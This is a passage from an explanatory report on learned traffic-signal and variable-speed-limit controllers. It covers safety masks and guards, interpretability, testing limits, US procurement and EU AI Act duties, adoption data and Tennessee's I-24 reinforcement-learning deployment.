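A bad policy would rarely trigger the monitor, because the local controller would refuse the conflicting command first. Neither layer uses information about how a command arose, so they protect a street equally well whether the command comes from SCATS, a neural network or a technician's typing error.

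### What the cabinet lets through

The monitor checks which lights are on, and the controller's timers check how long each light has lasted, but a sequence of lights can pass both checks all day and still serve people badly.

Conventional controllers run the phases in a fixed order, so ending the main road's green at its maximum length guarantees a waiting side road its turn. A policy that can pick any phase next removes that guarantee, because it can alternate between the main road's straight-ahead and left-turn phases and never reach the side road.

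A learned policy may even do best by keeping a side road on red for minutes, if its reward is based on total delay. Suppose that serving the side road delays 20 main-road drivers by ten seconds each, and that one side-road car arrives every three minutes. Total delay is lowest if the side road gets a green about every four and a half minutes, long after most drivers would have decided the light was broken. A failed detector makes the problem worse, because neither the policy nor the controller has any record that a car is there.

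Queues can also back up into the junction behind them. The signal 400 metres north of our crossing might release 15 cars per lane per cycle while the crossing sends it 21. At about seven metres per car, the lane holds 57, and the queue fills it in about 13 minutes. Northbound drivers then enter the crossing legally on green, cannot leave it, and block the east-west road.

The manual's rules on pedestrian intervals govern how long the walk signal lasts but don't limit how long pedestrians wait for it. The City of Sydney council wants a maximum wait of 45 seconds. In a state government trial at a crossing in Manly, a Sydney suburb, longer or more frequent greens for pedestrians reduced unsafe crossing by 34%, so a long wait is a safety problem as well as an inconvenience.

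Slow drift is the hardest of these failures to notice because no single day looks like a fault. A frozen policy keeps responding as it did when training ended, even after a new school or shopping centre changes the traffic. FHWA recommends automated performance measures, which continuously record how a signal is working and let engineers retime it from the results without expensive modelling. An agency with a learned controller needs something similar, plus a rule for when a worsening trend should lead to retraining or a return to the old plans.

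### Masks and guards on one phase diagram

The usual American arrangement of eight phases, which Kwesiga and colleagues used for their controller, looks like this at our crossing:

| | North-south road | North-south road | East-west road | East-west road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring 1 | 1: southbound left | 2: northbound straight | 3: westbound left | 4: eastbound straight |
| Ring 2 | 5: northbound left | 6: southbound straight | 7: eastbound left | 8: westbound straight |

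A permitted pair has one phase from each ring, both serving the same road. On the north-south road, the pairs are 1 and 5, 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 2 and 6. The east-west road has four corresponding pairs.

Suppose phases 2 and 6 have been green for 12 seconds, and a pedestrian is walking alongside the northbound traffic, so phase 2 must stay green until second 19. The policy scores the pair 4 and 8 at 0.50, 3 and 7 at 0.25, 2 and 6 at 0.15, and 2 and 5 at 0.10. Its first choice would end phase 2 before the pedestrian finishes crossing. Action masking removes every pair without phase 2, so the policy picks 2 and 6, the higher-scoring of the two that remain. At the next decision, ten seconds later, the pedestrian's crossing time has ended and all eight pairs are available again.

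A safety guard can override the policy's choice. For example, the agency might decide that no detected car should wait more than 120 seconds. If a driver waiting to turn left from the westbound approach reaches that limit and the policy picks phases 2 and 6 again, the guard substitutes phases 3 and 8, which give both westbound movements a green after the usual yellow and all-red. Similar guards can shorten the northbound green when a detector shows the road ahead is full, or limit how long a pedestrian waits. The learned speed-limit system on Interstate 24 in Tennessee has four guards.

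Some researchers have put safety into the reward instead. Chen and colleagues describe projects that penalise long red lights, predicted rear-end conflicts or a modelled crash risk. Unlike a correct mask, a penalty makes a bad choice less likely but not impossible. An engineer can also check a mask or guard without knowing anything about the policy, because the rule holds for every output the policy could produce. For an agency, this is the most valuable property of a mask or guard, and the reason to keep the rules short enough to read.

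Guards also have weaknesses. If two drivers on conflicting phases reach the 120-second limit together, one must wait longer, so someone has to calculate the true maximum wait. A pedestrian still on the crossing may need phase 2 to continue just when the guard is due to end it, so the rules need an order of precedence, as preemption has. A guard that relies on detectors cannot help a car that no detector has registered. The simplest remedy is to serve every phase at set intervals whether or not anyone seems to be waiting, though this wastes some green time. If a guard overrules the policy hundreds of times a day, the agency is mostly running the guard rather than the policy.

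A policy trained with masking learns to choose among the actions it will actually have, although in Sim2Signal masking only at decision time also helped.

### Policies that people can read

Masks and guards limit what a policy can do, but they don't show why it chooses one phase over another. Chen and colleagues cover two ways to make the policy itself inspectable.

One way to make a trained network easier to inspect is to copy it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For example, a tree might keep the light green if it has been green for under 20 seconds, and otherwise change it if more than six cars wait on the cross street and fewer than three on this one. To build such a tree with a method called VIPER, researchers run the network in simulation, record its choices and fit a tree to them. They then run the tree, record what the network would have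 done in the situations the tree reaches, and fit again. The fitting gives more weight to states where a wrong choice would lose the most future reward. The agency has to run the tree itself on the street, because if the network stays in control, engineers have inspected a different policy from the one in use.

The other way is to make the policy respond to each input in only one direction. Each phase gets a score based on quantities such as its queue and waiting time, and a longer queue can only raise the score. Engineers can then read the parameters as weights and adjust them. They can also rule out odd behaviour, such as a policy that stops serving a street because its queue has grown from 15 cars to 16. But this guarantee covers only the measured queue. A loop detector's count falls when cars stop on top of it, so the score can drop when the real queue is longest.

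Other researchers leave the policy unchanged and estimate which inputs influenced its decisions. In a simulated roundabout, one such analysis found that detectors further upstream had more influence, since they are better indicators of congestion. Such estimates may help an engineer find a mistake, but they don't restrict what the policy does.

It is less clear how much performance a readable policy loses, and Chen and colleagues give no figure. There must be some loss where the best policy is complicated. A tree that asks at most five questions has to sort the 38 billion combinations of queue lengths at our crossing into at most 32 groups and give one answer for each group. A tree that asks up to ten can have 1,024 groups and match the network more closely, but an official could no longer check it in an afternoon. In the simulator where the network was trained, the simpler policy will usually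 do somewhat worse. On a real street the difference could shrink or even reverse if the network partly learned the simulator's peculiarities. If a learned controller gains only the few per cent that adaptive control usually does, a readable copy that loses that gain would leave the agency with little reason to switch.

### Why a clean test year is not a guarantee

Could an agency skip all this and just test the policy for long enough? Suppose one signal makes a decision every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million a year, and goes a full year without a failure, meaning a decision that the agency's engineers would call unacceptable.

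At 95% confidence, a year without a failure at one signal is compatible with a rate of up to about three failures per signal per year. If each decision fails with probability p, the chance of a clean year is (1 − p) raised to the power of 3.15 million. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a year is about 3 divided by 3.15 million, or roughly one in a million. Across a city with 1,000 signals, the limit is about 3,000 failures a year, though the true number may be far lower. To bring the limit down to one failure a year for the whole city, the agency would need 3,000 signal-years without a failure, which means three years on all 1,000 signals or 30 years on 100 of them.

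The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that decisions are independent, that all have the same chance of failing, and that future traffic will resemble the test year's. Consecutive decisions concern nearly the same queues, and failures are likely to cluster, such as during a snowstorm or while a detector is dead. If a whole day counts as one trial, a year without failures is still compatible with about three bad days a year, each containing 8,640 decisions. Signals that share a policy and the same weather may also fail together, in which case testing 1,000 of them for a year gives less evidence than 1,000 independent years. Simulated years are easy to run, but they only tighten the limit on failures inside the simulator.

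Testing works much better on the cabinet's conflict monitor than on a learned policy. A monitor with 16 channels has 120 pairs of channels that could conflict, and a technician can create every one of those conflicts on a bench. WSDOT has a written test method for the monitor supplied with each cabinet. A computer could also list a policy's decision for all 38 billion combinations of queue lengths, but whether a decision leaves a side street stuck on red depends on the decisions before and after it, and there are far too many sequences to test.

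## What approvals, staff and contracts does an agency need?

A US agency that buys adaptive signal control with federal money must list its requirements for the system before it picks a product, then test the product against them. It also needs a contract that covers faults, updates and security, and staff who can keep the detectors and software working for years. The federal process doesn't exclude learned controllers, but it is built around software whose behaviour an operator can set and check item by item.

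The Neil Street project in Champaign, which Illinois shut down in 2017, is a useful example because Benekohal and colleagues published its requirements, scoring method and a dated list of steps.

### The federal rule

Part 940 of Title 23 of the Code of Federal Regulations applies to intelligent transportation systems (ITS), which include any electronics or information processing that makes road traffic safer or more efficient. FHWA's *Systems Engineering for ITS* says an agency must document a "systems engineering analysis" for each ITS project. The analysis has seven parts, none of which concerns how the software reaches its decisions. They cover the portion of the region's ITS plan that the project carries out, each participating agency's role, the requirements, the alternatives that could meet them, the ways of buying the system, the standards and tests that apply, and the procedures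 and resources for running it.

FHWA wants the effort to match the project's risk, but even a low-risk project needs written requirements and a final check that the system meets them. Some states go further than the federal rule. The Minnesota transportation department's *Intelligent Transportation Systems (ITS) Systems Engineering (SE)* applies the same process to state-funded projects that connect to other ITS equipment.

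FHWA's *Information Memo Systems Engineering for ITS projects* lists new signals that will not join a coordinated system, upgrades to existing signals, and retiming as examples of work outside the rule. A learned policy running an isolated intersection, or a vendor's software update that replaces an engineered optimiser with a trained one, might therefore not need the analysis. An agency that wants to review such changes should write that right into its contract.

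### Neil Street, from first draft to acceptance

FHWA's *Model Systems Engineering Documents for Adaptive Signal Control Technology (ASCT) Systems* (2012) gives engineers sample statements to choose from and adapt into four documents. The concept of operations describes the streets and what the operators need, and the system requirements list what the system must do to meet those needs. The verification plan covers testing the product against that list, and the validation plan covers measuring whether traffic improved as intended. FHWA estimates that an experienced signal operator can make a first pass through the needs and requirements in one or two days, and warns that the exercise may show an agency that it is not ready for adaptive control.

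The Champaign team followed these templates. In its concept of operations, the team explained that the old plans could not detect when a peak had begun, or adjust to traffic before and after games and concerts at the university.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August–October 2013 | Researchers draft the requirements, and a panel of mostly state engineers comments twice |
| October 2013–June 2014 | University purchasing, state procurement and state ethics offices review them |
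| 17 July 2014 | Bids open |
| 29 September 2014 | The panel selects SynchroGreen |
| December 2014 | The university signs the contract and issues the order |
| 27 April 2015 | Installation starts |
| 10 November 2015 | The project accepts the system after six months of adjustments |
| 5 May 2017 | The state shuts it down |

The purchase took 14 months, though the team had allowed three. The state procurement office had many questions, and after several meetings it approved the requirements almost unchanged. More than two years passed between the first draft and acceptance, and the system then ran for less than 18 months.

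Bidders could earn up to 1,000 points, 800 for how well they met the requirements and for their experience and schedule, and 200 for price. The cheapest bid would get all 200 price points and the others a proportional share, so a bid 25% above the cheapest would get 160. Any requirement containing "shall" or "must" was mandatory, and a bidder that failed one would be disqualified whatever its score.

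Three companies bid. One submitted an incomplete proposal, and another did not meet a mandatory requirement to keep a signal on Kirby Avenue, 583 feet from Neil Street, coordinated with the Neil Street signal so that queues would not block the junction between them. The university asked the remaining bidder for a better final offer, but the company did not make one.

Purchasing can go faster. The City of Conway, Arkansas (2016) planned eight weeks from advertising for an adaptive system to making a recommendation to the city council, though it had finished its analysis before advertising. It required commercially available software that was "previously installed, tested and proven". That is sensible for a city spending public money, but it excludes any controller that has run only in simulation. If every city required the same, no learned controller could get its first street installation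 through ordinary purchasing.

### What a requirement looks like

The needs listed for Neil Street included responding quickly to sudden, large shifts in traffic. The matching requirement was that when the system detects a large change in demand, it "shall respond more quickly than normal operation", within limits that the user sets. Beside each requirement, the form had columns for "meets" and "does not meet".

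This requirement is easy to pass because it contains no number. The system could satisfy it by adding three seconds of green when the queue needed thirty. Champaign accepted SynchroGreen, which still failed to respond properly to the concert traffic described earlier. Benekohal and colleagues advise that traffic engineers write the requirements and include only what a system can achieve in the conditions on that street.

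The next table lists five of FHWA's sample requirements, shortened, and compares how an agency could check them on an engineered optimiser and on a learned policy.

| Requirement | Check on an engineered optimiser | Check on a learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Never run a phase shorter than its minimum | Command a shorter phase and watch the controller refuse | The same |
| Leave adaptive mode when more than a set number of detectors fail | Disconnect one detector too many | The same, but its behaviour with fewer failures needs separate tests |
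| Change its operation to keep queues within the available space when traffic meets the user's criteria | Set the criteria, create those conditions, watch it respond | Try many queues and count the successes |
| Let the user choose when the objective changes, for example to moving the most traffic | Change the setting | Possible only if the training covered each objective |
| Report data in a form that can explain the system's behaviour "to public and politicians" | Show the calculation, such as the saturation of each approach | Show the inputs and the scores of each action |

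In the first two rows, the agency is testing parts that engineers wrote, regardless of what runs above them. Testing gets harder in the third row. With an engineered rule, a technician can set the queue threshold to ten seconds, leave a van on the loop and see the green change, and the rule will act the same way tomorrow. A trained policy has no such threshold to check. The vendor can test it on 50 different queues, but even if it passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, by the same arithmetic as for the clean test year.

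FHWA's samples repeatedly use the phrase "user-specified" because operators expect to set limits, routes and objectives themselves. A policy trained to minimise total delay has that objective built in. If the city later wants to protect a side street, someone has to change the reward and retrain the policy, and the new version has to go through verification from the beginning.

FHWA tells agencies to specify what a system must do before considering how it does it, so a learned policy can in principle compete on equal terms. An agency could write its strictest requirements for the guards, such as a limit on waiting time, and test them like any other fixed rule. It could also require a frozen, numbered version of the policy, a library of traffic situations to rerun on each new version, and written approval before any update goes live. The policy's own decisions would remain unverified, but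 these requirements would firmly limit the harm a bad decision could do.

### Keeping it running

Adaptive control needs maintenance long after an agency accepts the system, and FHWA cautions that it is not "set and forget". Engineers still have to keep ordinary timing plans up to date, work that adaptive control was supposed to replace, because the system falls back on those plans when something fails.

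*Federal Highway Administration Research and Technology Evaluation Final Report* (Radin, Chajka-Cadin and colleagues, 2018) evaluated FHWA's adaptive-control programme, partly through a 2015 survey of 212 American agencies. Among agencies that had adopted adaptive control, 32% complained that it needed too much extra detection or communications equipment, the most common complaint on the list. In an earlier trial in Gahanna, Ohio, of ACS Lite, a low-cost system that FHWA developed, the adaptive control malfunctioned whenever detection did, and one broken communication link often made traffic worse.

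Trained staff are harder to obtain than detectors. Only 37% of agencies that adopted adaptive signals had assigned staff to run the system regularly, and 32% had trained staff comprehensively. One state engineer told the evaluators that the vendor would come for a week at a time and that the staff felt lost as soon as it left. The engineer would have needed about four months with no other duties to learn the system. At about a quarter of the agencies, a substantial part of the adaptive signals did not regularly run in adaptive mode.

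In the survey's representative sample, adopters averaged 11.3 full-time employees in signal operations and maintenance, twice as many as non-adopters. They also ran twice as many signals (414 against 203), so both groups had about 2.7 employees per 100 signals. But larger departments can spare one person to specialise. For a learned controller, that specialist would also have to know when a policy needs retraining, a skill few signal departments have had reason to develop.

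An agency can get some of the benefit without handing over control. Utah's engineers check traffic signal performance data every day to find and fix faults, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025). On one corridor they also used software that recommends new offsets, and the share of vehicles arriving on green rose from 79% to 87%.

An agency depends on the vendor for as long as it uses the system. FHWA's samples include a fixed number of years of software updates, a warranty, and a separate maintenance contract that sets repair times. Conway insisted on keeping its existing signal controllers and central software so that the new system would not tie its technicians to a second brand of equipment. Suppliers also leave the market. Of the 17 adaptive systems that Radin and colleagues list as available or under development in the United States by 2015, five were not on sale.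 One of those five, Marlin, which grew out of reinforcement-learning research at the University of Toronto, was still under development.

### Security and liability

Adaptive control needs connections that an isolated cabinet doesn't have. The Neil Street requirements included monitoring and control over the internet from a university laboratory and a state office, as well as passwords, alerts and a log of user actions. Conway specified Windows 7 for its office computers and Windows Server 2012 for the central server. Microsoft ended regular support for Windows 7 in January 2020 and for Server 2012 in October 2023, well within the working life of a traffic signal. Unless the contract includes paid updates, the city ends up running software that no longer gets routine security fixes.

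In 2014, computer scientists at the University of Michigan showed, with a road agency's permission, that they could take over a network of nearly 100 traffic signals because its radio links were unencrypted and its equipment still had factory passwords. Conflict monitors would still have prevented conflicting greens, but attackers could have caused long delays. A controller that responds to traffic data can also be manipulated without a password by anyone who can feed it false detector readings.

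After a crash, lawyers usually ask first what the lights were showing, and FHWA's sample requirements include a time-stamped log of every phase. In the United States, who pays depends on state law, which varies. Road agencies generally have some protection for decisions that required judgement, such as an engineer's choice of a timing plan, and much less for failing to repair a signal they knew was broken.

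A learned policy doesn't fit that pattern neatly. An engineer may have approved the policy and its limits, but no engineer chose the timing in force when the crash happened. The agency would be in a stronger position if it had signed limits, test records and a log showing that the signal had stayed within those limits, and in a weak one if it had known for months that the policy was misbehaving. What the vendor owes the agency depends largely on the contract, and vendors negotiate over the wording. A new European Union product liability directive counts software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person will be able to claim against its maker if the product was placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

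### Rules on AI itself

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, counts an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to serve as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and automatic logs, and design for human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For road traffic, the provider carries out the conformity assessment without an outside inspector. The agency using the system must assign competent people to oversee it, monitor its operation and keep the logs for at least six months.

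A signal optimiser falls under these duties only if it counts as both AI and a safety component under the Act. Software that only carries out rules people wrote does not count as AI, so SCOOT and SCATS would probably not qualify, whereas a trained policy plainly does. A safety component either performs a safety function or endangers people or property when it fails.

A learned conflict monitor would clearly be a safety component, but whether a learned optimiser is one is arguable. Its maker can argue that its purpose is to save time, and that the local controller and the monitor prevent conflicting greens whatever the optimiser does. A regulator can answer that a signal stuck on red leads people to cross against it, as the Manly trial suggested, and that a badly managed queue can reach back over a railway crossing. It seems safer for an agency to plan on the regulator's reading, at least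 where the optimiser can hold a pedestrian or a side street at red without a fixed limit. A guard that enforces such limits makes the street safer and strengthens the argument that the optimiser is not a safety component.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes road traffic.

American and British guidance is looser. A White House memorandum from April 2025 lists the safety-critical functions of traffic control systems among the "high-impact" uses of AI, which need testing before deployment and human oversight. But it binds only federal agencies, and states, counties and cities run nearly all American signals. Those governments can use the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023. Britain's Department for Transport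 published an action plan in 2025 to encourage and manage AI in transport, but it sets no approval test for signal controllers.

### How many American signals are adaptive?

FHWA began funding adaptive control in 1992. The first products had mixed results in field tests, and most of the agencies surveyed afterwards thought such systems too expensive, at about $100,000 per intersection beyond the ordinary equipment. FHWA then funded the cheaper ACS Lite. From 2009 it stopped developing systems and instead promoted any developer's, offering workshops, training and the model documents through a programme called Every Day Counts.

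The often repeated claim that adaptive control runs fewer than 1% of American signals comes from that campaign, around 2011 and 2012, and is out of date. Radin and colleagues counted 54 deployments by 2009, 169 by 2012 and 224 by 2015. If a typical deployment covered 15 to 20 intersections, which fits what adopters reported, 224 deployments would cover 1.1% to 1.5% of the country's roughly 300,000 signals. One very large installation, such as Los Angeles's own system, would raise the share further.

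A reliable newer rate is hard to establish because FHWA's programme collected no adoption data after 2012, and a university database that tracked installations ended or shrank at about the same time. Even the 2015 count is therefore probably too low. Adoption looks different when measured by agency instead of by signal. In the representative sample, 23% of agencies had deployed adaptive control or were deploying it, but only 17% of those invited replied, and interested agencies were probably more likely to answer.

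Radin and colleagues credit FHWA with speeding up adoption. The consultants and vendors they interviewed agreed, and states that received presentations or technical help were more likely to have at least one system. But the evaluators could not tell whether the help created interest or went to states that were already interested. They worked for a research centre inside the same federal department, which may have inclined them to view FHWA favourably.

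### Justified caution, or fear of blame?

By 2015, only 11% of the signal departments sampled had never heard of adaptive control, and 29% had considered it but not deployed it. Most therefore had reasons other than lack of awareness for not using it.

Agencies have strong reasons to be cautious about adaptive control. In the better field studies, it gained little over well-kept timing plans. Non-adopters also seem to judge their own needs roughly correctly, since 49% said that ordinary timing handles at least 80% of their traffic conditions, compared with 36% of adopters. Among agencies that knew of the technology but had not bought it, the main obstacles were its expense (43%), lack of funding (41%), lack of expertise (33%) and insufficient proof of benefit (32%). An agency with too few technicians to repair its loop detectors is right not to buy a system that depends on those detectors.

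The rival explanation is that officials have little incentive to take risks, because drivers blame the city when a signal jams the main road but rarely thank an engineer for saving them 20 seconds. One industry interviewee told the evaluators that "bureaucrats are not risk takers" and care about their pensions and job security. Another described a cultural problem in much of the traffic industry. Both worked in an industry that wants to sell to agencies, so they had reason to blame the customer. The survey cannot settle the matter either, since few officials would give fear of blame as their reason, and both careful and frightened officials could respectably answer "not enough proof of benefit".

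Most of the Florida counties studied earlier had no schedule for ordinary retiming, although updating a plan is cheap, familiar and unlikely to make the news. Fear of a visible failure can't explain that, but shortages of money and staff can, as can the lack of any reward for saving drivers time. Money matters, since 76% of adopters said that available funding had contributed to their decision, while only 11% mentioned falling prices. Some agencies also put up with visible failure for longer than their incentives would predict, as the year of rising complaints on Newberry Road showed.

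Changing one factor at a time would give better evidence of why agencies hold back. If the reason is caution, the agencies that expect the most benefit, those with erratic traffic, old signal plans and enough staff, should buy first, and a well-run on-off trial in one city should make neighbouring cities more likely to adopt. If the reason is fear of blame, such a trial should change little, but adoption should rise if a state offered to cover liability or a vendor accepted it, even without new evidence about performance. Records of why agencies rejected or removed systems would also help if collected at the time, though even a good record may support both explanations, as the reasons for the Neil Street shutdown did.

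Caution and understaffing seem to explain most of the slow uptake of adaptive control. Incentives probably matter more for learned controllers. The first city to install one takes all the risk, and every other city can use the resulting evidence for free, so it is rational for each city to wait even if the technology is good. Outside funding for the first few installations would remove that reason to wait, provided the old plans were kept ready and the results were published whether or not the controllers worked.

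## How did a learned controller come to run on Interstate 24?

On 8 March 2024, a policy trained by reinforcement learning began setting the speed limits shown on signs along 17 miles of Interstate 24 southeast of Nashville, Tennessee. The state had previously run the signs on written rules. It switched to the policy after more than two months of shadow testing, and fixed rules still limit what the policy can post. The policy has warned drivers of slow traffic more often and sooner than the old rules would have. The evidence that it reduced crashes is much weaker, because most of the crash data come from the months before it took over.

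### The road and the grant

The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) calls I-24 between Nashville and Murfreesboro the most congested highway in the state. The road carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day. Adding lanes would cost billions, so the state put up 67 overhead gantries with electronic signs, about half a mile apart. There are 34 westbound, towards Nashville, and 33 eastbound. Each gantry shows one speed limit for all lanes and can close a lane with a red X.

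A variable speed limit (VSL) on a road like this is mainly meant to prevent rear-end crashes. Traffic on I-24 moves in stop-and-go waves every morning, and a driver can go from free-flowing traffic into a queue moving more than 50 mph slower. Gantries before the queue show lower limits so that drivers slow down early.

A $2.6 million federal grant, which the state matched, made it cheaper for Tennessee to go first. It paid for an "AI decision support system" on top of the signs. Vanderbilt University's announcement, *Vanderbilt, TDOT awarded grant from U.S. Department of Transportation* (2020), described one system that would coordinate speed limits, ramp meters and the signals on nearby streets. By the end of the grant, the ramp meters had not been built, and construction delays had kept the street signals from going live in time for the evaluation. A learned policy did come to control the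 speed limits.

### One policy for 67 gantries

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, explain how the policy works. Each gantry makes its own decision every 30 seconds, but all 67 run the same trained network with the same parameters. A gantry uses five inputs:

- the speed of traffic at its own radar sensor, which is usually just past the gantry
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor
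- the speed and the occupancy at the sensor of the next gantry upstream
- the limit that the next gantry downstream has just chosen

The last gantry that drivers reach therefore chooses first, and its choice passes back up the road one gantry at a time. This chain of choices is each gantry's only source of information about traffic several miles away.

The policy can set the speed limit to 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. Its training reward had three parts. The "adaptability" part penalised high limits in congested traffic, the safety part rewarded limits that fell smoothly towards the back of a queue, and the mobility part rewarded high limits when traffic allowed them.

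The researchers, most of them at Vanderbilt University, trained the policy in TransModeler, a simulator that models each vehicle individually. The training road was a seven-mile, four-lane stretch of I-24 with eight gantries and a busy on-ramp. In the first simulated hour, 1,850 vehicles entered each lane, enough to form a queue at the ramp. In the second hour, the flow halved so that the queue could clear. Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, although obedient drivers also slow the ones behind them. The researchers then tested the policy on a simulated copy of the whole westbound road, with 34 gantries, several bottlenecks and different rates of compliance.

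The team trained the policy in simulation partly because supply problems delayed the gantries and radar units until 2023, so the field data they had planned to use did not exist. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* that they put the simulation-trained policy directly on the road and that it was robust to the mismatch between simulated and real data. Tennessee's report, however, describes the system as "now learning from real-world scenarios". The researchers' published design includes no learning from road data, so the state's phrase probably refers to engineers adjusting the software.

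The state learned from the delay to wait until the sensors are working and checked before developing a model. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Validate Field Devices and Data Streams* (2026) passes this lesson on to other agencies. The advice is sensible, but I-24 is also evidence that a policy can transfer without field data if its task is narrow and ordinary roadside sensors supply its inputs.

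### The mask and the three guards

Four safeguards restrict what the policy can display on the signs. The first is action masking. American rules allow the speed limit to drop by at most 10 mph from one gantry to the next where the signs are slowing traffic. Before the policy selects a limit for a gantry, the software removes every option more than 10 mph above the limit already selected for the next gantry downstream. Limits may rise by any amount as drivers leave a queue.

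Three safety guards then correct the choice:

1. *Speed matching.* When the policy picks 30 mph, or picks 70 while occupancy is high, the software replaces the choice with the measured traffic speed, rounded up to the next ten. The mask's ceiling still applies, and choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass unchanged.
2. *Local maximum.* The posted limit cannot exceed the legal maximum for that stretch, which is 70 mph on most of the road but 65 or 55 on some of it. Operators can also lower the maximum temporarily, for example at roadworks.
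3. *No single-gantry bounce.* If one gantry shows a higher limit than both of its neighbours, the software lowers it to the higher of the two neighbouring limits.

Suppose seven westbound gantries stand before and after two short queues. The traffic speeds and the policy's choices are invented, but the corrections follow the published rules. Drivers reach gantry 1 first, and the software starts with gantry 7.

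| Gantry | Traffic speed | Highest choice the mask allows | Policy's choice | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 mph | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 58 mph | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 25 mph | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 38 mph | 40 | 40 | 30 (no bounce) |
| 5 | 22 mph | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 44 mph | 70 | 70 | 50 (speed matching) |
| 7 | 63 mph | 70 | 70 | 65 (local maximum) |

At gantry 6, the policy picks 70 although traffic is heavy and moving at 44 mph, so speed matching lowers the limit to 50. At gantry 4, traffic speeds up briefly between the two queues. Posting 40 there would have drivers speed up and then brake again within a mile, so the software holds the limit at 30. Two more gantries upstream would show 60 and 70, so a driver passes 70, 60, 50, 40 and 30 in turn. The first reduced limit comes a mile and a half before the first 30.

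In the 2024 paper's version of the bounce rule, the software lowers the middle gantry's speed limit to match the lower of the two neighbouring limits, and in the 2025 paper's version to match the higher. For limits of 30, 60 and 50 in the direction of travel, the 2024 version would post 30, 30 and 50, and the 2025 version 30, 50 and 50. Both prevent the bounce, but the 2025 version ends the slow zone one gantry earlier.

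The order of the corrections also matters, because the software applies the local maximum after the mask. A gantry showing 70 mph could stand just before one capped at 55, a drop of 15 mph, if the legal limits were laid out that way. The state's traffic management software also checks every limit against the constraints before posting it, and a separate check like this is well suited to catching such interactions.

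The speed-matching guard came from Tennessee's traffic management centre, not from a safety regulation. The centre required posted limits to stay close to actual speeds so that staff could explain them to drivers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out more unusual ways of breaking up traffic waves, which may need limits that look wrong to drivers. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) gives an idea of the benefit this could give up. In its traffic model of a 5.6-kilometre stretch of this corridor, ideal speed limits would have removed 58.5% of the delay on eight congested days, or between half a minute and two minutes per vehicle. That is an upper bound, and real drivers would not follow ideal limits exactly.

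In return, operators got a standard they could apply by eye. Sydney's officials once checked the algorithm behind SCATS on a single page. A trained network cannot be checked that way, but anyone in the control room can compare a posted speed limit with the speed of the traffic under it.

### From written rules to the learned policy

The signs went live on 20 June 2023, and by September the new decision support system was running them on written rules. The core rule was to post a speed limit close to the current speed of traffic. Engineers updated this rule several times to make it react faster. The agency therefore had months of experience with the signs, the sensors and drivers' reactions before a learned policy controlled the signs.

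From 1 January 2024 the learned policy ran in a shadow test on live radar data. The researchers watched its choices, adjusted the rules around it and tested again until they were satisfied with its behaviour. On 8 March it took control of all 67 gantries at once. This was a bolder step than SCOOT's engineers had recommended, since they advised cities to turn on one level of optimisation at a time. However, a wrong speed limit is less dangerous than a wrong green light, because a driver who sees 70 above a stationary queue has lost a warning but can still see the queue.

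Every new version of the software goes through the same steps before it enters service. Developers first debug it with real-time data. A test copy at Vanderbilt then runs on live traffic data for about a month while the researchers monitor its decisions. For user acceptance testing, the team then connects the new version to the state's traffic management software and works through a checklist of expected responses. Vanderbilt also keeps a mirror of the live system running to spot faults quickly. By December 2024 the team had taken 16 releases through this process. These included new data feeds and other functions as well as changes to the speed-limit algorithm, so they were not 16 versions of the policy.

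Operators' opinions of the system are harder to use as evidence than Tennessee's report suggests. Four staff members answered its survey, and only one, a morning-shift operator, answered the questions about the decision support system. That operator rated its suggestions five out of five and praised a cut in the activation threshold from three minutes to 30 seconds. But the form listed those answers under the period from September 2023 to 8 March 2024, when the written rules, rather than the learned controller, were in control. Some operators use the signs in a way that nobody had planned. When a low speed limit appears at an unusual time or place, they point a camera there and sometimes find a crash before anyone has reported it.

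### Better warnings, and sooner

In June 2024 the learned policy took over the signs and the written rules moved to shadow. The researchers compared the two on 15 weekday mornings, using seven westbound gantries on a stretch where 276 cameras track individual vehicles. They used the camera data to build a detailed map of speeds, then simulated a driver entering each lane every 15 seconds. If a simulated driver slowed below 30 mph between two gantries, the first gantry should have been showing 30 when the driver passed it.

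The learned policy gave a correct warning in 88.6% of these cases and the written rules in 74.4%. The researchers call this a 14% improvement, although it is 14 percentage points. The learned policy missed 11.4% of the slowdowns and the rules missed 25.6%, so it cut missed warnings by more than half. False warnings were about equally rare, at 1.6% and 1.7%, so the improvement did not come from posting 30 mph more freely.

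This comparison is the best evidence for the learned policy because both methods received the same radar readings of the same traffic. Drivers never reacted to the method running in shadow, but that matters less for warnings, because a warning is right or wrong depending on the traffic ahead. The comparison may still slightly favour the learned policy, since only that policy influenced drivers' speeds. It also covers only one direction, one time of day and about a tenth of the gantries.

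In the same experiment, the learned policy's score depended on which sensors were used to grade it. It scored 98.0% against the radar data it also used as input, but 88.6% against the cameras. The radar feed averages speeds over 90 seconds and all lanes, so short slowdowns are missing from both the policy's input and the radar-based evaluation. The researchers calculated that the same policy would have scored 94.0% with camera data as its input, so about half of its misses came from the sensors. A city would face the same problem if it graded a learned signal controller with the controller's own detectors.

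Response times also improved. The researchers marked 546 unexpected slowdowns on radar plots from 1 January to 20 June 2024, most of which matched an incident in the traffic centre's records. On average, the learned policy lowered a limit less than a minute after a slowdown began, compared with 2.15 minutes for the written rules. The traffic centre's incident reports came more than nine minutes after the start, though operators have to confirm an incident before they log it. The learned policy was still in shadow for the first ten weeks of this period, but that makes little difference to a measure of reaction time.

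### How often the policy was in charge

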